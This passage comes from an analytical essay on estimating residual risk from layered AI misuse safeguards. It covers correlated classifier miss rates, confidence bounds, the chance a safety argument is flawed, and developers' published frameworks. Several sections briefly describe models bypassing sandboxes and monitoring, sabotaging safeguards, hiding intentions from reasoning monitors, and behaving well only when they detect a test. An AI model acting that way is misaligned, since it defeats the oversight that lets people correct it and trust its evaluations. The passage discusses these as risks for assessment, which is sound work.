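Here the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.10, so the result is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Eckhardt and Lee's formula has the same form but uses the variance in the difficulty of the inputs. The variance here reflects the developer's uncertainty about the miss rate, so a better test can reduce it. If refusal training has a known miss rate of 20%, the shared uncertainty about the other two layers raises the residual risk from 0.002 to 0.004 severe events a year. If all three layers shared the unknown rate, the expected joint miss rate would be 0.4%, four times the product of their means.

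George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan described this problem in nuclear engineering in *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981). A plant may have many valves of the same type, and an analyst estimates their failure rate from a single pool of data. A simulation that draws a separate rate for each valve treats the errors in those rates as independent, even though they come from the same estimate. The correct method is to draw one rate in each run and use it for all the valves.

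Engineers now call this link the *state-of-knowledge correlation*. According to Deng (2018), multiplying mean inputs gives roughly the simulated mean only when the simulation leaves out the correlation. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, provides guidance on including the correlation in a plant's risk assessment.

### Ranges on every input

The running example needs a range for each of its five inputs. In this invented set, the developer is 90% sure that the true value lies within the range, and the best guess is as likely to be too high as too low:

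| Input | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 200 | 100–400 |
| Chance of a severe outcome if fully assisted | 0.5% | 0.1–2.5% |
| Input classifier's miss rate | 10% | 5–20% |
| Output classifier's miss rate | 10% | 5–20% |
| Refusal training's miss rate | 20% | 10–40% |

Analysts usually combine such ranges by *Monte Carlo simulation*, the method of repeated random draws behind SaferAI's cyber estimates. If each input follows a lognormal distribution, in which doubling and halving are equally likely, a short calculation gives the same answer:

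1. The spread of each input is ln(k) / 1.645, where k is the factor between the best guess and either end of the range. A factor of 2 gives 0.42 and a factor of 5 gives 0.98.
2. If the errors are unrelated, the squares of the spreads add up. The total is 1.67, and its square root, 1.29, is the spread of the result.
3. The middle value of the result is still 0.002, but the mean is 0.002 × e^(1.67/2), or 0.0046.
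4. The tolerance is five times the middle value, which puts it ln(5) / 1.29, or 1.25 spreads, above the middle. A normal distribution exceeds that point 11% of the time.

The other rows below change one assumption each:

| Assumption | Middle value | Mean | 90% range | Chance of exceeding 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors, independent layers | 0.002 | 0.0046 | 0.0002–0.017 | 11% |
| All three miss rates are too high or too low together | 0.002 | 0.0078 | 0.0001–0.030 | 17% |
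| The two classifiers jointly miss three times what independence predicts, give or take a factor of two | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.0006–0.056 | 35% |

The 11% is the chance that the true yearly frequency is above the tolerance, not the chance of a severe event. Expected harm is calculated from the mean, which is more than twice the best guess because the true values of the inputs can be further above their estimates than below them.

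Whether the model passes now depends on which number the developer compares with the tolerance. In the top row, the mean passes but the 95th percentile, 0.017, does not. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts that an analyst may compare a mean, a 95th percentile or some other representative value with a guideline, and says the guideline should explain how to treat uncertainty. A developer that chooses the statistic after seeing the results could decide whether the model passes.

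More testing of the safeguards would leave most of the uncertainty in place, because the chance that a fully assisted attempt succeeds contributes more than half of the variance. Even perfect knowledge of all three miss rates would only cut the 11% to 6.5%. In real assessments, the largest uncertainty may be elsewhere. In their cyber study, Murray and colleagues found that experts' estimates of AI's effect varied much more for quantities, such as the number of actors, than for probabilities. The factor of two on the 200 attempts is therefore probably too narrow.

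Often nobody knows how the errors are related. *Dependence in Probabilistic Modeling, Dempster-Shafer Theory, and Probability Bounds Analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) reviews methods for bounding the distribution of the result in such cases without assuming that the errors are independent.

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, warn against using the mean failure rate to calculate the chance of surviving many demands. Suppose the two doubtful classifiers have a joint miss rate of either 0% or 4%, equally likely, and there is no third layer. An attacker with 50 independent tries then has either no chance or an 87% chance of getting through at least once, so the overall chance is about 44%. Using the mean rate of 2% for every try would give 64%. This overstates the risk here, and a developer that used the mean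 to decide how many tries to allow would misjudge how the risk grows with each try.

### Multiplying upper limits

Some developers may prefer to state an upper limit for each layer. Suppose three separate tests show, each with 95% confidence, that each of two classifiers misses at most 10% and refusal training misses at most 20%. The limits multiply to 0.2%, but the developer cannot claim 95% confidence in that figure, even if the layers fail independently. Each limit has a 5% chance of being too low, and in the worst case, where no two are too low at once, there is a 15% chance that at least one is. The guaranteed confidence is therefore only 85%.

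Littlewood and Povyakalo prove the corresponding rule for two uncertain rates. The product of the rates is below the product of their upper limits, except with a probability no greater than the sum of the chances that each rate exceeds its own limit. The actual confidence may be much higher than this rule guarantees. With three 95% limits, if the errors are unrelated and follow equally wide lognormal distributions, the true product is below the product of the limits about 99.8% of the time. If the three estimates are always too high or too low together, this figure is 95%. A developer that wants a guaranteed 95% without knowing how the errors are related needs 98.3% confidence in each limit, which raises the number of attempts in a zero-failure test from 72 to 97.

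An upper limit also gives no information about how bad things are when it is wrong. Suppose all that the developer knows about the two classifiers is that each limit of 10% has 95% confidence. In the worst case, both limits fail together and the classifiers then miss everything:

0.95 × 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 5.95%

With refusal training at 20%, the expected residual risk would be 0.0119 severe events a year, above the tolerance. If the developer could rule out any miss rate above 30%, the worst case for the classifiers would fall to 1.4% and the residual risk to 0.0028. In a more extreme case from Littlewood and Povyakalo, with 95% limits of one in 100,000 and one in 100, the mean of the product could be about 0.05, half a million times the product of the limits.

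They have also heard safety assessors defend a rule of thumb of multiplying pessimistic values, so that the pessimism makes up for ignoring the dependence. They show that raising each mean by one standard deviation is enough when two rates are uncertain. The doubtful classifiers would each count as missing 20%, for a joint rate of 4%, which is above the correct 2%. With three layers, one standard deviation may not be enough. If there is a 1% chance that all three miss everything, and otherwise they miss nothing, the raised values multiply to 0.13%, but the expected joint miss rate is 1%.

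### The chance that the argument is wrong

All of these ranges assume that the formula itself is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

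In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe. The reader's overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

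Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might create a dangerous black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper argues that the upper bound on the risk depends mostly on the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

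The same formula works for yearly frequencies. Suppose the running example's argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and that the true residual risk would then be 0.10 severe events a year, the figure for the best single layer alone:

0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.0118

That is above the tolerance. Better layers would hardly help, because the flawed case alone contributes 0.01. The total stays within the tolerance only if the chance of a flaw is 8.2% or less.

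Ord and colleagues suggest looking separately for flaws in the theory, the model and the calculation. In the running example, the theory might be wrong to assume that harm comes from separate, countable attempts. The model might leave out a route around the layers, and the calculation might multiply miss rates where it should multiply catch rates. If the theory had a 99% chance of being right, the model a 93% chance given that the theory was right, and the calculation a 98% chance given that both were, the whole argument would have about a 90% chance of being right.

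*SAGE* includes a similar allowance in its rule for individual responses. The rule gives weight 1 − ε to the estimated risk and ε to the worst possible loss, and the operator must declare ε in advance. If the worst case in the running example is that the safeguards stop nothing, ε can be at most 0.8%.

### The objection that the 10% is a guess

A critic who may choose any number can block any release by choosing a large one. The historical error rates that Ord and colleagues collected do not show which number to use. By one estimate, between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff make dose errors about 1–2% of the time. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors. These rates fall on both sides of 8.2%, many of the errors were minor, and none of them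 concerns AI safeguards.

Leaving the term out, however, amounts to guessing that the chance of a flaw is 0%, which is harder to defend than 5% or 10%. The decision depends only on whether the chance is above or below 8.2%, so it does not require a precise number. Someone who says 10% should be able to name a likely flaw or point to a record of similar assurances that turned out to be wrong. The developer should have comparable evidence for a lower figure.

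A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. The running example's estimate of 0.002 is less extreme, but the true figure could still be almost 1 higher if the safeguards stopped nothing, and it can be at most 0.002 lower.

A second argument can reduce the doubt. Suppose the developer also has a red team measure the effort needed to get past the whole system, and this argument has a 10% chance of being flawed too. Suppose the residual risk is 0.002 if either argument is sound. If their flaws are independent, both are flawed 1% of the time and the total is 0.003. If the second argument is flawed in half the cases where the first is, the total is 0.0069. The developer needs evidence that the arguments are independent, just as it does for layers. In their methodology paper,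 Murray and colleagues note that simple ways of combining confidence in safety cases often assume independence without justification.

Under the NRC's guidance, an analyst can proceed without assigning a probability to the flaw by repeating the calculation under a plausible alternative assumption and checking whether the result still meets the guideline. If it does not, the plant's operator may still get approval by adding compensatory measures or monitoring. An AI developer following this approach would state that the residual risk is 0.10 if the layers fail together, then restrict access until joint tests indicate that this is unlikely.

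### When multiplication is justified

In one kind of two-layer system, probabilities can be multiplied safely even if the layers' failures are not independent. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, had in mind the shutdown system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant. Its main protection system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that they contain no faults. A much simpler hard-wired system can also shut down the reactor. It might be *perfect*, meaning that no design fault would stop it from acting when needed, however long it ran.

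Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a given demand, and let p_B be the probability that B is imperfect. Then

probability that both fail ≤ p_A × p_B

The proof has three steps:

1. Both can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, because a perfect B never fails.
2. As a worst case, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. Once p_A and p_B are known, A's failure on one demand gives no information about whether B contains a flaw, so the two probabilities multiply.

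The third step does not hold for two ordinary classifiers, because inputs that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. But B's perfection is a property of the whole channel and does not vary between inputs.

Doubts about p_A and p_B can still be related, for example if both channels follow the same mistaken requirements. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for such shared problems, which gives C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B, the same form as the common-cause bound. With C at one in 100,000, p_A at one in 1,000 and p_B at one in 100, the system fails about twice in 100,000 demands, and C accounts for half of those failures. UK assessors commonly refuse to accept values below about one in 10,000 or 100,000, however good the evidence looks.

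Suppose that the harm in the running example requires an AI agent to contact outside computers, and the developer adds a gate that allows connections only to a short, fixed list of addresses. The developer puts the chance that the gate is imperfect at 5%. It credits the other three layers with only the 10% miss rate of the best one, so it does not need them to be independent:

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%, or 0.005 severe events a year

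That is half the tolerance, and C can reach 0.5% before the total exceeds it. However, the 0.005 averages two very different cases. Leaving C aside, there is a 95% chance that the residual risk is zero and a 5% chance that it is as high as 0.10 every year until someone finds the flaw.

Few AI safeguards could meet the conditions:

| Safeguard | Possibly perfect? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of addresses an agent may contact | Yes, if the harm requires other addresses | The code can be short enough to check completely |
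| Permission check that keeps a dangerous tool from unvetted accounts | Yes, if the harm requires that tool | The rule is simple and does not depend on judging a request's meaning |
| List of forbidden phrases | No | The code is simple, but attackers can reword requests |
| Learned classifier | No | Tests have already found misses |
| Refusal training | No | Tests have already found misses |

Littlewood and Rushby say a single failure in testing disproves the claim that a channel is perfect, and the developer must then replace the channel. A classifier that misses 10% of attempts is certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the formula reduces to p_A, the other layer's miss rate. Littlewood and Povyakalo say their results do not apply when both channels are too complex to be possibly perfect.

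A mathematical proof that the code meets its specification is good evidence, but the specification may be wrong. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate monitor could detect low fuel, but the warning computer discarded its signal unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of those computers still counted as healthy although its commands were not reaching the pumps. An address gate's specification could have a similar gap if a permitted website forwarded traffic elsewhere.

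*SAGE* applies this kind of checking to who can authorise an action. Its design gives classifiers no way to approve disclosure to outsiders, and the paper verifies that separation in a simplified model of the system. The real code could have faults that the simplified model leaves out, so p_B would still be above zero. Because the check covers only authorisation, it also would not stop the main model from giving a harmful answer.

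### Reporting the result

*SAGE* requires estimates of the common-cause share γ and of the correlations between layers as part of the evidence for release. The running example's original three layers, without the gate, could have this entry:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.002 severe events a year from best guesses; mean 0.0046 |
| Range | 90% range 0.0002–0.017; 11% chance of exceeding the tolerance of 0.01 |
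| Dependence assumption | Layers fail independently; errors in the inputs are unrelated; no joint test |
| Verdict changes, if the best guesses are exact | γ above 0.8%, or φ between the classifiers above 0.44 |
| Verdict changes, if the mean must meet the tolerance | γ above 0.3%, or φ between the classifiers above 0.15 |
| Chance of a flawed argument | Not included; the mean exceeds the tolerance if this is above 5.7% and the flawed case is 0.10 |

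The limits on γ and φ tighten because uncertainty raises the means. The mean inherent risk is 1.76 severe events a year, so the required joint miss rate is 0.01 / 1.76, or 0.57%. The three miss rates multiply to a mean of 0.26%, which leaves

γ ≤ (0.0057 − 0.0026) / (1 − 0.0026) = 0.3%

The limit of 0.15 on φ is demanding. Kohli and *SynthAVE* reported average correlations of 0.34 to 0.53 between language-model judges. Those judges did other tasks, but if a developer's classifiers were about as correlated, its mean residual risk would exceed the tolerance, even though the residual risk calculated from its best guesses is a fifth of the tolerance.

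## Judging a developer's claim that layered safeguards are enough

A reviewer usually receives a conclusion, such as "the risk is low", and has to work back to the numbers that would make it true. Six questions, in this order, help to recover them:

1. What is the tolerance? The answer should be a frequency or yearly probability of a defined harm. It should say whether the limit covers one model, one developer or the whole industry.
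2. What inherent risk does the developer assume? The reviewer needs the baseline for comparison, and needs to know whether the model's refusals were off during the capability tests.
3. Which layers does the developer credit? Each needs a miss rate with its unit, per request or per attempt. The reviewer also has to know whether each layer can block by itself and which routes bypass them all.
4. Did anyone test the layers together? If so, the reviewer needs the number of attempts, who made them and how many got through.
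5. What do the layers share? Base models, training data, written policies, infrastructure and staff are the main things to check.
6. What would change the verdict? The developer should give the value of each input at which the risk exceeds the tolerance, and name the events that would trigger a new test.

Setting the risk tolerance first prevents anyone from choosing one to fit the result. Ziosi and colleagues likewise place the criteria for acceptable risk in the planning stage of risk management, before risk analysis.

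In the running example, the developer has good answers to the first three questions. On the fourth, it has only separate tests of the safeguards, so a reviewer cannot accept the figure of 0.002 severe events a year or conclude that the model is too dangerous. The correct finding is "not shown", and the reviewer should request a joint test of 299 representative attempts. The answer to the fifth question helps decide which attacks to include. If both classifiers learned from the same harmful examples, the test needs attacks unlike those examples.

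The developer also has to explain why a test result supports the claim. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticize an AI safety case that cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks but doesn't explain how the evidence supports it. A developer citing the 299 attempts would need to give a reason to think that they resemble what real attackers would do.

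### Which terms current documents state

Four sets of documents show how much of the calculation outsiders can reconstruct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives the safety case for one model and refers to Anthropic's company-wide *Risk Report* (2026) for misalignment risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's general rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes documentation that developers should complete before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) sets a numerical target for the company's model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries (requests for help with things like biological weapons).

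| Term | Anthropic, summary of the Opus 5.5 card | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, training guidelines | xAI, one-in-20 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | Implied by the rating "low" | Harm stated, frequency missing | Implied by what senior reviewers will accept | Harm stated, frequency missing |
| Inherent risk | Implied by capability categories | Implied by capability thresholds | Hazard stated, frequency missing | Missing |
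| Joint miss rate | Implied by comparisons with earlier models | Implied by "sufficiently minimize" | Missing | Stated per query, missing per attempt |

### Tolerance and inherent risk

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. That definition is precise enough to count events. But the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which could mean one event in 50 years or one in 5,000. In the running example, safeguards could miss 2% of attempts under the first reading but only 0.02% under the second.

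Anthropic's ratings have the same problem. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, Anthropic says it had rated Claude Fable 5's alignment risk "very low". By September, the overall rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment was "low". In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic refers to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which presumably explains the change. It is a good sign that new evidence changed the rating. But without numbers, a reader can't tell whether the estimated risk rose by half or tenfold, or how much further it could rise before Anthropic would call it unacceptable.

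Anthropic and OpenAI both use capability as a proxy for inherent risk. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline is useful because rivals' releases cannot gradually move it. However, OpenAI may adjust its requirements under its framework's marginal risk provision if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A reviewer should therefore ask which baseline a particular decision used.

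Neither category includes a number of attempts or a chance of success. A reviewer could use Righetti's estimate for engineered viruses, under which AI adds 0.85 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, and ask the developer whether its own figure would be higher or lower.

### Miss rates

xAI's one-in-20 limit is the easiest of these to put into the formula, but the result depends on what a query represents. If each query were a whole attempt, a 5% miss rate would give the running example 0.05 severe events a year, five times the tolerance. It would be low enough only for an inherent risk of 0.2 or less. If an attacker had 50 independent tries and needed one answer, the chance of getting through would be 92%.

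Stelling and colleagues found no measurable threshold for misuse safeguards in the frameworks they scored. This limit is at most a partial threshold, because it isn't derived from a risk tolerance. It dates from August 2025, and companies revise these documents often, so a reviewer should confirm that a target is still in force before relying on it.

Anthropic describes the cyber safeguards on Opus 5.5 as comparably robust to those on Fable 5.1. It has also chosen a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce false alarms, and has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. All three statements are relevant to the joint miss rate, but the card's summary does not turn them into an estimate of that rate. Finding no critical jailbreak is much stronger evidence after 10,000 serious attempts than after 100, and the size of a margin can be measured only against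 a defined limit.

The summary also reports that Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. Its behavior improved in longer conversations about biological weapons. A reviewer therefore needs new miss rates for this model for each harm, even where Anthropic kept the same external safeguards.

Some of Anthropic's testing focuses on a single layer. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of building an internal method that finds at least as many serious jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties run against its biological weapons classifiers over nearly five months. Stronger attackers test those classifiers better, but the comparison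 does not give a miss rate for the classifiers and the model's refusals together.

### An overlap figure that is easy to misread

Anthropic has published one result that looks like evidence about how two layers perform together. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that Claude assesses each conversation for harm immediately after it answers. On Claude Fable 5, this self-assessment flags 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more resource-intensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

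Suppose that 1,000 conversations are harmful and the classifier flags 900 of them. Self-assessment would flag 78% of those, or 702. But the joint miss rate depends on the 100 that the classifier missed, which the 78% does not cover. The rate could be anywhere from 0%, if self-assessment catches all 100, to 10%, the classifier's own miss rate, if it catches none. To measure the joint rate, Anthropic would have to find harmful conversations that the classifier missed, perhaps from red-team exercises in which people know what they asked for, then run self-assessment on them and count how many it flags.

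Self-assessment doesn't block harmful answers either. It flags conversations for investigation afterwards, which can help with bans and with finding new jailbreaks. Because the same model gives the answer and assesses it, a prompt that gets the model to help might also get it to rate the conversation as harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment may miss people who deliberately try to get around it.

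### Shared causes

The Preparedness Framework identifies one potentially large common cause of safeguard failures. A model with strong cyber skills might bypass sandboxes (closed environments for running a model) and monitoring, and so compromise OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. The framework also lists models that collude with their overseers or sabotage safeguards as a research area. If testing finds such a capability in a model at the High or Critical level, the case for its safeguards must hold up despite that capability. But the framework does not say how to estimate the probability that a model will undermine its safeguards in these ways.

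OpenAI's training guidelines go further in one respect, because they include steps that could keep layers from failing together. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes them, the guidelines are based on alignment training, containment and monitoring, and cover only training, not deployment. They recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. If graders rewarded reasoning that looked good, the model could learn to hide bad intentions, and the training meant to make it safe would then cause a monitor that reads the reasoning to fail.

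The guidelines also add human layers. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers should review each safety case, and each should be able to veto the training run. Suppose three reviewers would each approve 20% of the runs they should stop. If their mistakes were independent, all three would approve only 0.8% of those runs. But they read the same document, and if it left out a serious problem, all three might well miss it. One remedy would be to give one of them separate access to the test results.

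Anthropic's Risk Report rates unknown severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior in general as "very unlikely". Four claims support that rating, and they draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training processes for the current models and an alignment assessment. Each claim alone supports a rating of only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into a stronger conclusion is reasonable if they would not all be wrong for the same reason.

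Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being misaligned and takes two checks, which an aligned model always passes and a misaligned one passes 30% of the time. If the checks err independently, a model that passes both has a 2.2% chance of being misaligned. If every misaligned model that passes one check also passes the other, the chance is 7%. Anthropic's report lists a possible cause of such shared errors among its limitations, which is that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. A model that behaved well only when it noticed a test could make both the alignment assessment and some of the experience with earlier models misleading.

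An outside reviewer can agree with a conclusion without accepting the reasoning behind it. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, questioned the Risk Report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. A board that reads only that METR affirmed the low risk would think the argument was stronger than METR did.

### What would change the verdict

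Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development at the "Critical" capability level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI placed Astra at that level for cybersecurity in September 2026, so a reviewer of that decision would ask for the standard and for evidence that the safeguards met it. The reviewer must also check which version of the framework applied, because *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it.

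The training guidelines have a more automatic trigger: the affected run should pause if nobody confirms a high-priority safety alert within a set time. A rule that needed someone to order the pause would fail whenever that person was asleep or unconvinced.

A trigger also needs a consequence. If a finding of "not shown" would have no effect on the release, the developer has not really adopted a tolerance. Nathan Calvin, a critic whom thezvi quotes, says that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot provide enough assurance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has challenged parts of Calvin's wider criticism.

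### What the EU Code requires

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. For each serious risk, a developer must normally define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. The tiers may also include risk estimates. The developer must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and may proceed only if each risk and the overall risk are acceptable.

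The Code lets developers set their own risk tolerance and does not require numbers. An estimate can be qualitative, so "moderate" can be a valid answer.

It does require a safety margin appropriate to the risk. The margin must allow for rising capabilities, for weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, and for safeguards that people bypass or switch off. The developer must also report the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, which is close to the sixth question above.

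The acceptance rules do not require evidence that safeguards fail independently. A regulator could still raise the issue as a question about the safety margin, since a wrong assumption of independence is a weakness in the assessment. The running example's fivefold margin covers a correlation of up to 0.44 between the classifiers, but not the worst case, in which the joint miss rate is 50 times the product of their individual miss rates. A developer that reports a fivefold margin should therefore say how much of it is for dependence and how much is for everything else, because the full margin cannot be counted toward both.

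OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers these duties and similar ones in California. When announcing it in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. A regulator who wants to know what OpenAI considers acceptable will therefore probably have to return to the phrase "sufficiently minimize".

### Whether to multiply at all

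SaferAI's researchers, among others, want developers to use numbers. A developer that releases a model accepts some frequency of harm whether or not it calculates one, so refusing to estimate the risk does not avoid the judgment. With figures, readers can see disagreements that a word like "acceptable" can hide, and they can tell which assumption to examine. In the running example, a reviewer who knows that the model fails once the common-cause share passes 0.8% can look for a cause that common.

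Critics reply that the precision has no basis in data. Nuclear engineers have decades of records of pumps that failed to start, but nobody has comparable records of AI-assisted catastrophes. Experience would also be slow to correct a bad estimate. If the true residual risk were 0.1 severe events a year, ten times the tolerance, there would still be about an even chance of no event in seven years, and until one occurred the developer could point to its clean record.

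This objection is serious for the inherent risk, which rests mostly on expert judgment, but much weaker for the joint miss rate, which a red team can measure in weeks. Unlike a single rating of "low", multiplying at least keeps the two estimates separate, so a reviewer can treat the inherent risk as a rough range and demand real evidence for the miss rate.

The more troubling problem is that the people who choose the inputs often want the model to pass. Suppose an honest calculation gives the running example's developer 0.012 severe events a year, just above the tolerance. If the developer then lowers each of the five inputs by 30%, the result falls to

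0.012 × 0.7⁵ = 0.002

Every input in the example is uncertain by at least a factor of two, so none of the five changes would look unreasonable by itself. Feakins and colleagues describe a related danger that safety engineers call "paper safety", in which a document exists to confirm a decision already made. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, rather than because it survived its tests. By the same reasoning, if a developer first makes the calculation in the week before release, it is unlikely to have influenced the design.

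Defenders of numbers can answer that verbal ratings are at least as easy to manipulate, and that manipulating a number leaves more evidence. The developer can commit to its inputs before the tests, and someone with no stake in the release can set the inherent risk. Another suggestion is for a second team to write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, which the reviewer would read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues are doubtful, since industry authorities such as the UK's Ministry of Defence have reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. A reviewer can still recalculate with every input 30% higher. In the running example, this gives 0.002 × 1.3⁵, or 0.0074, which is still within the tolerance.

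### Layers as a rule or as a result

A regulator could avoid much of this dispute by requiring several layers regardless of what the calculation shows. Nuclear regulators have debated that idea for decades. *On the Role of Defense in Depth in Risk-Informed Regulation* (Sorensen, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1999) describes two views. Under the *structuralist* view, for each barrier, designers consider what would happen if it failed, and the regulations require another barrier to deal with the consequences. Under the *rationalist* view, the regulator sets numerical limits, analysts calculate the plant's risk, and extra layers compensate for the remaining uncertainty in the calculation.

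The two views can lead to different reactor designs. If a calculation showed that the core would almost never melt, a rationalist might accept a weaker containment, the structure that keeps radioactive material in. A structuralist would still require a strong one, because the calculation includes only the accidents that someone thought of. In 1979, part of the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted, and the containment held nearly all of the radioactive material.

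Rationalists reply, with good reason, that asking "what if this fails?" never tells anyone when to stop adding barriers, and every barrier has drawbacks. Every AI classifier blocks some legitimate users, and Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. A rule that counts layers also rewards near copies. Yang's four language-model judges would satisfy a rule requiring four layers, but they were equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Without measurements, a regulator could not tell them from four layers that really differ.

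When a nuclear plant's operator wants to change its license on the basis of a risk calculation, the US regulator requires both that the calculated increase in risk be small and that the change preserve defense in depth and adequate safety margins. Sorensen, Apostolakis and colleagues discuss a similar compromise, in which the main barriers are compulsory and risk calculations are used to set the details within them.

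In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes layers that "reduce dependence on any single safeguard", and concludes from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxing alone cannot contain highly capable models. OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system-level controls after release. It judges whether the combined protections are sufficient at each stage, which is the right thing to judge. But a reviewer would need separate evidence for each stage, because a joint miss rate measured in a sandbox does not apply to a model with internet access.

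A structural rule can also be specific enough to test. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. For the running example, a milder version would be that no single failure lasting a month may push the year's risk above the tolerance. The layers already add 0.002 severe events a year when they all work, so a failure may add at most 0.008. Assuming that the remaining layers fail independently and that attackers do not rush to exploit the gap:

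| What stops working | Severe events a year while it is down | Added by one month |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | 0.02 | 0.0015 |
| Output classifier | 0.02 | 0.0015 |
| Refusal training | 0.01 | 0.0007 |
| Both classifiers | 0.2 | 0.0165 |

The example passes if each failure affects only one layer. But if both classifiers run on one server, a single server fault disables both, and the example breaks the rule. The developer could move one classifier to separate infrastructure, or make sure to notice and repair the fault within about two weeks. It could also have the system refuse all requests while the classifiers are down, which removes the extra risk but makes every outage visible to customers.
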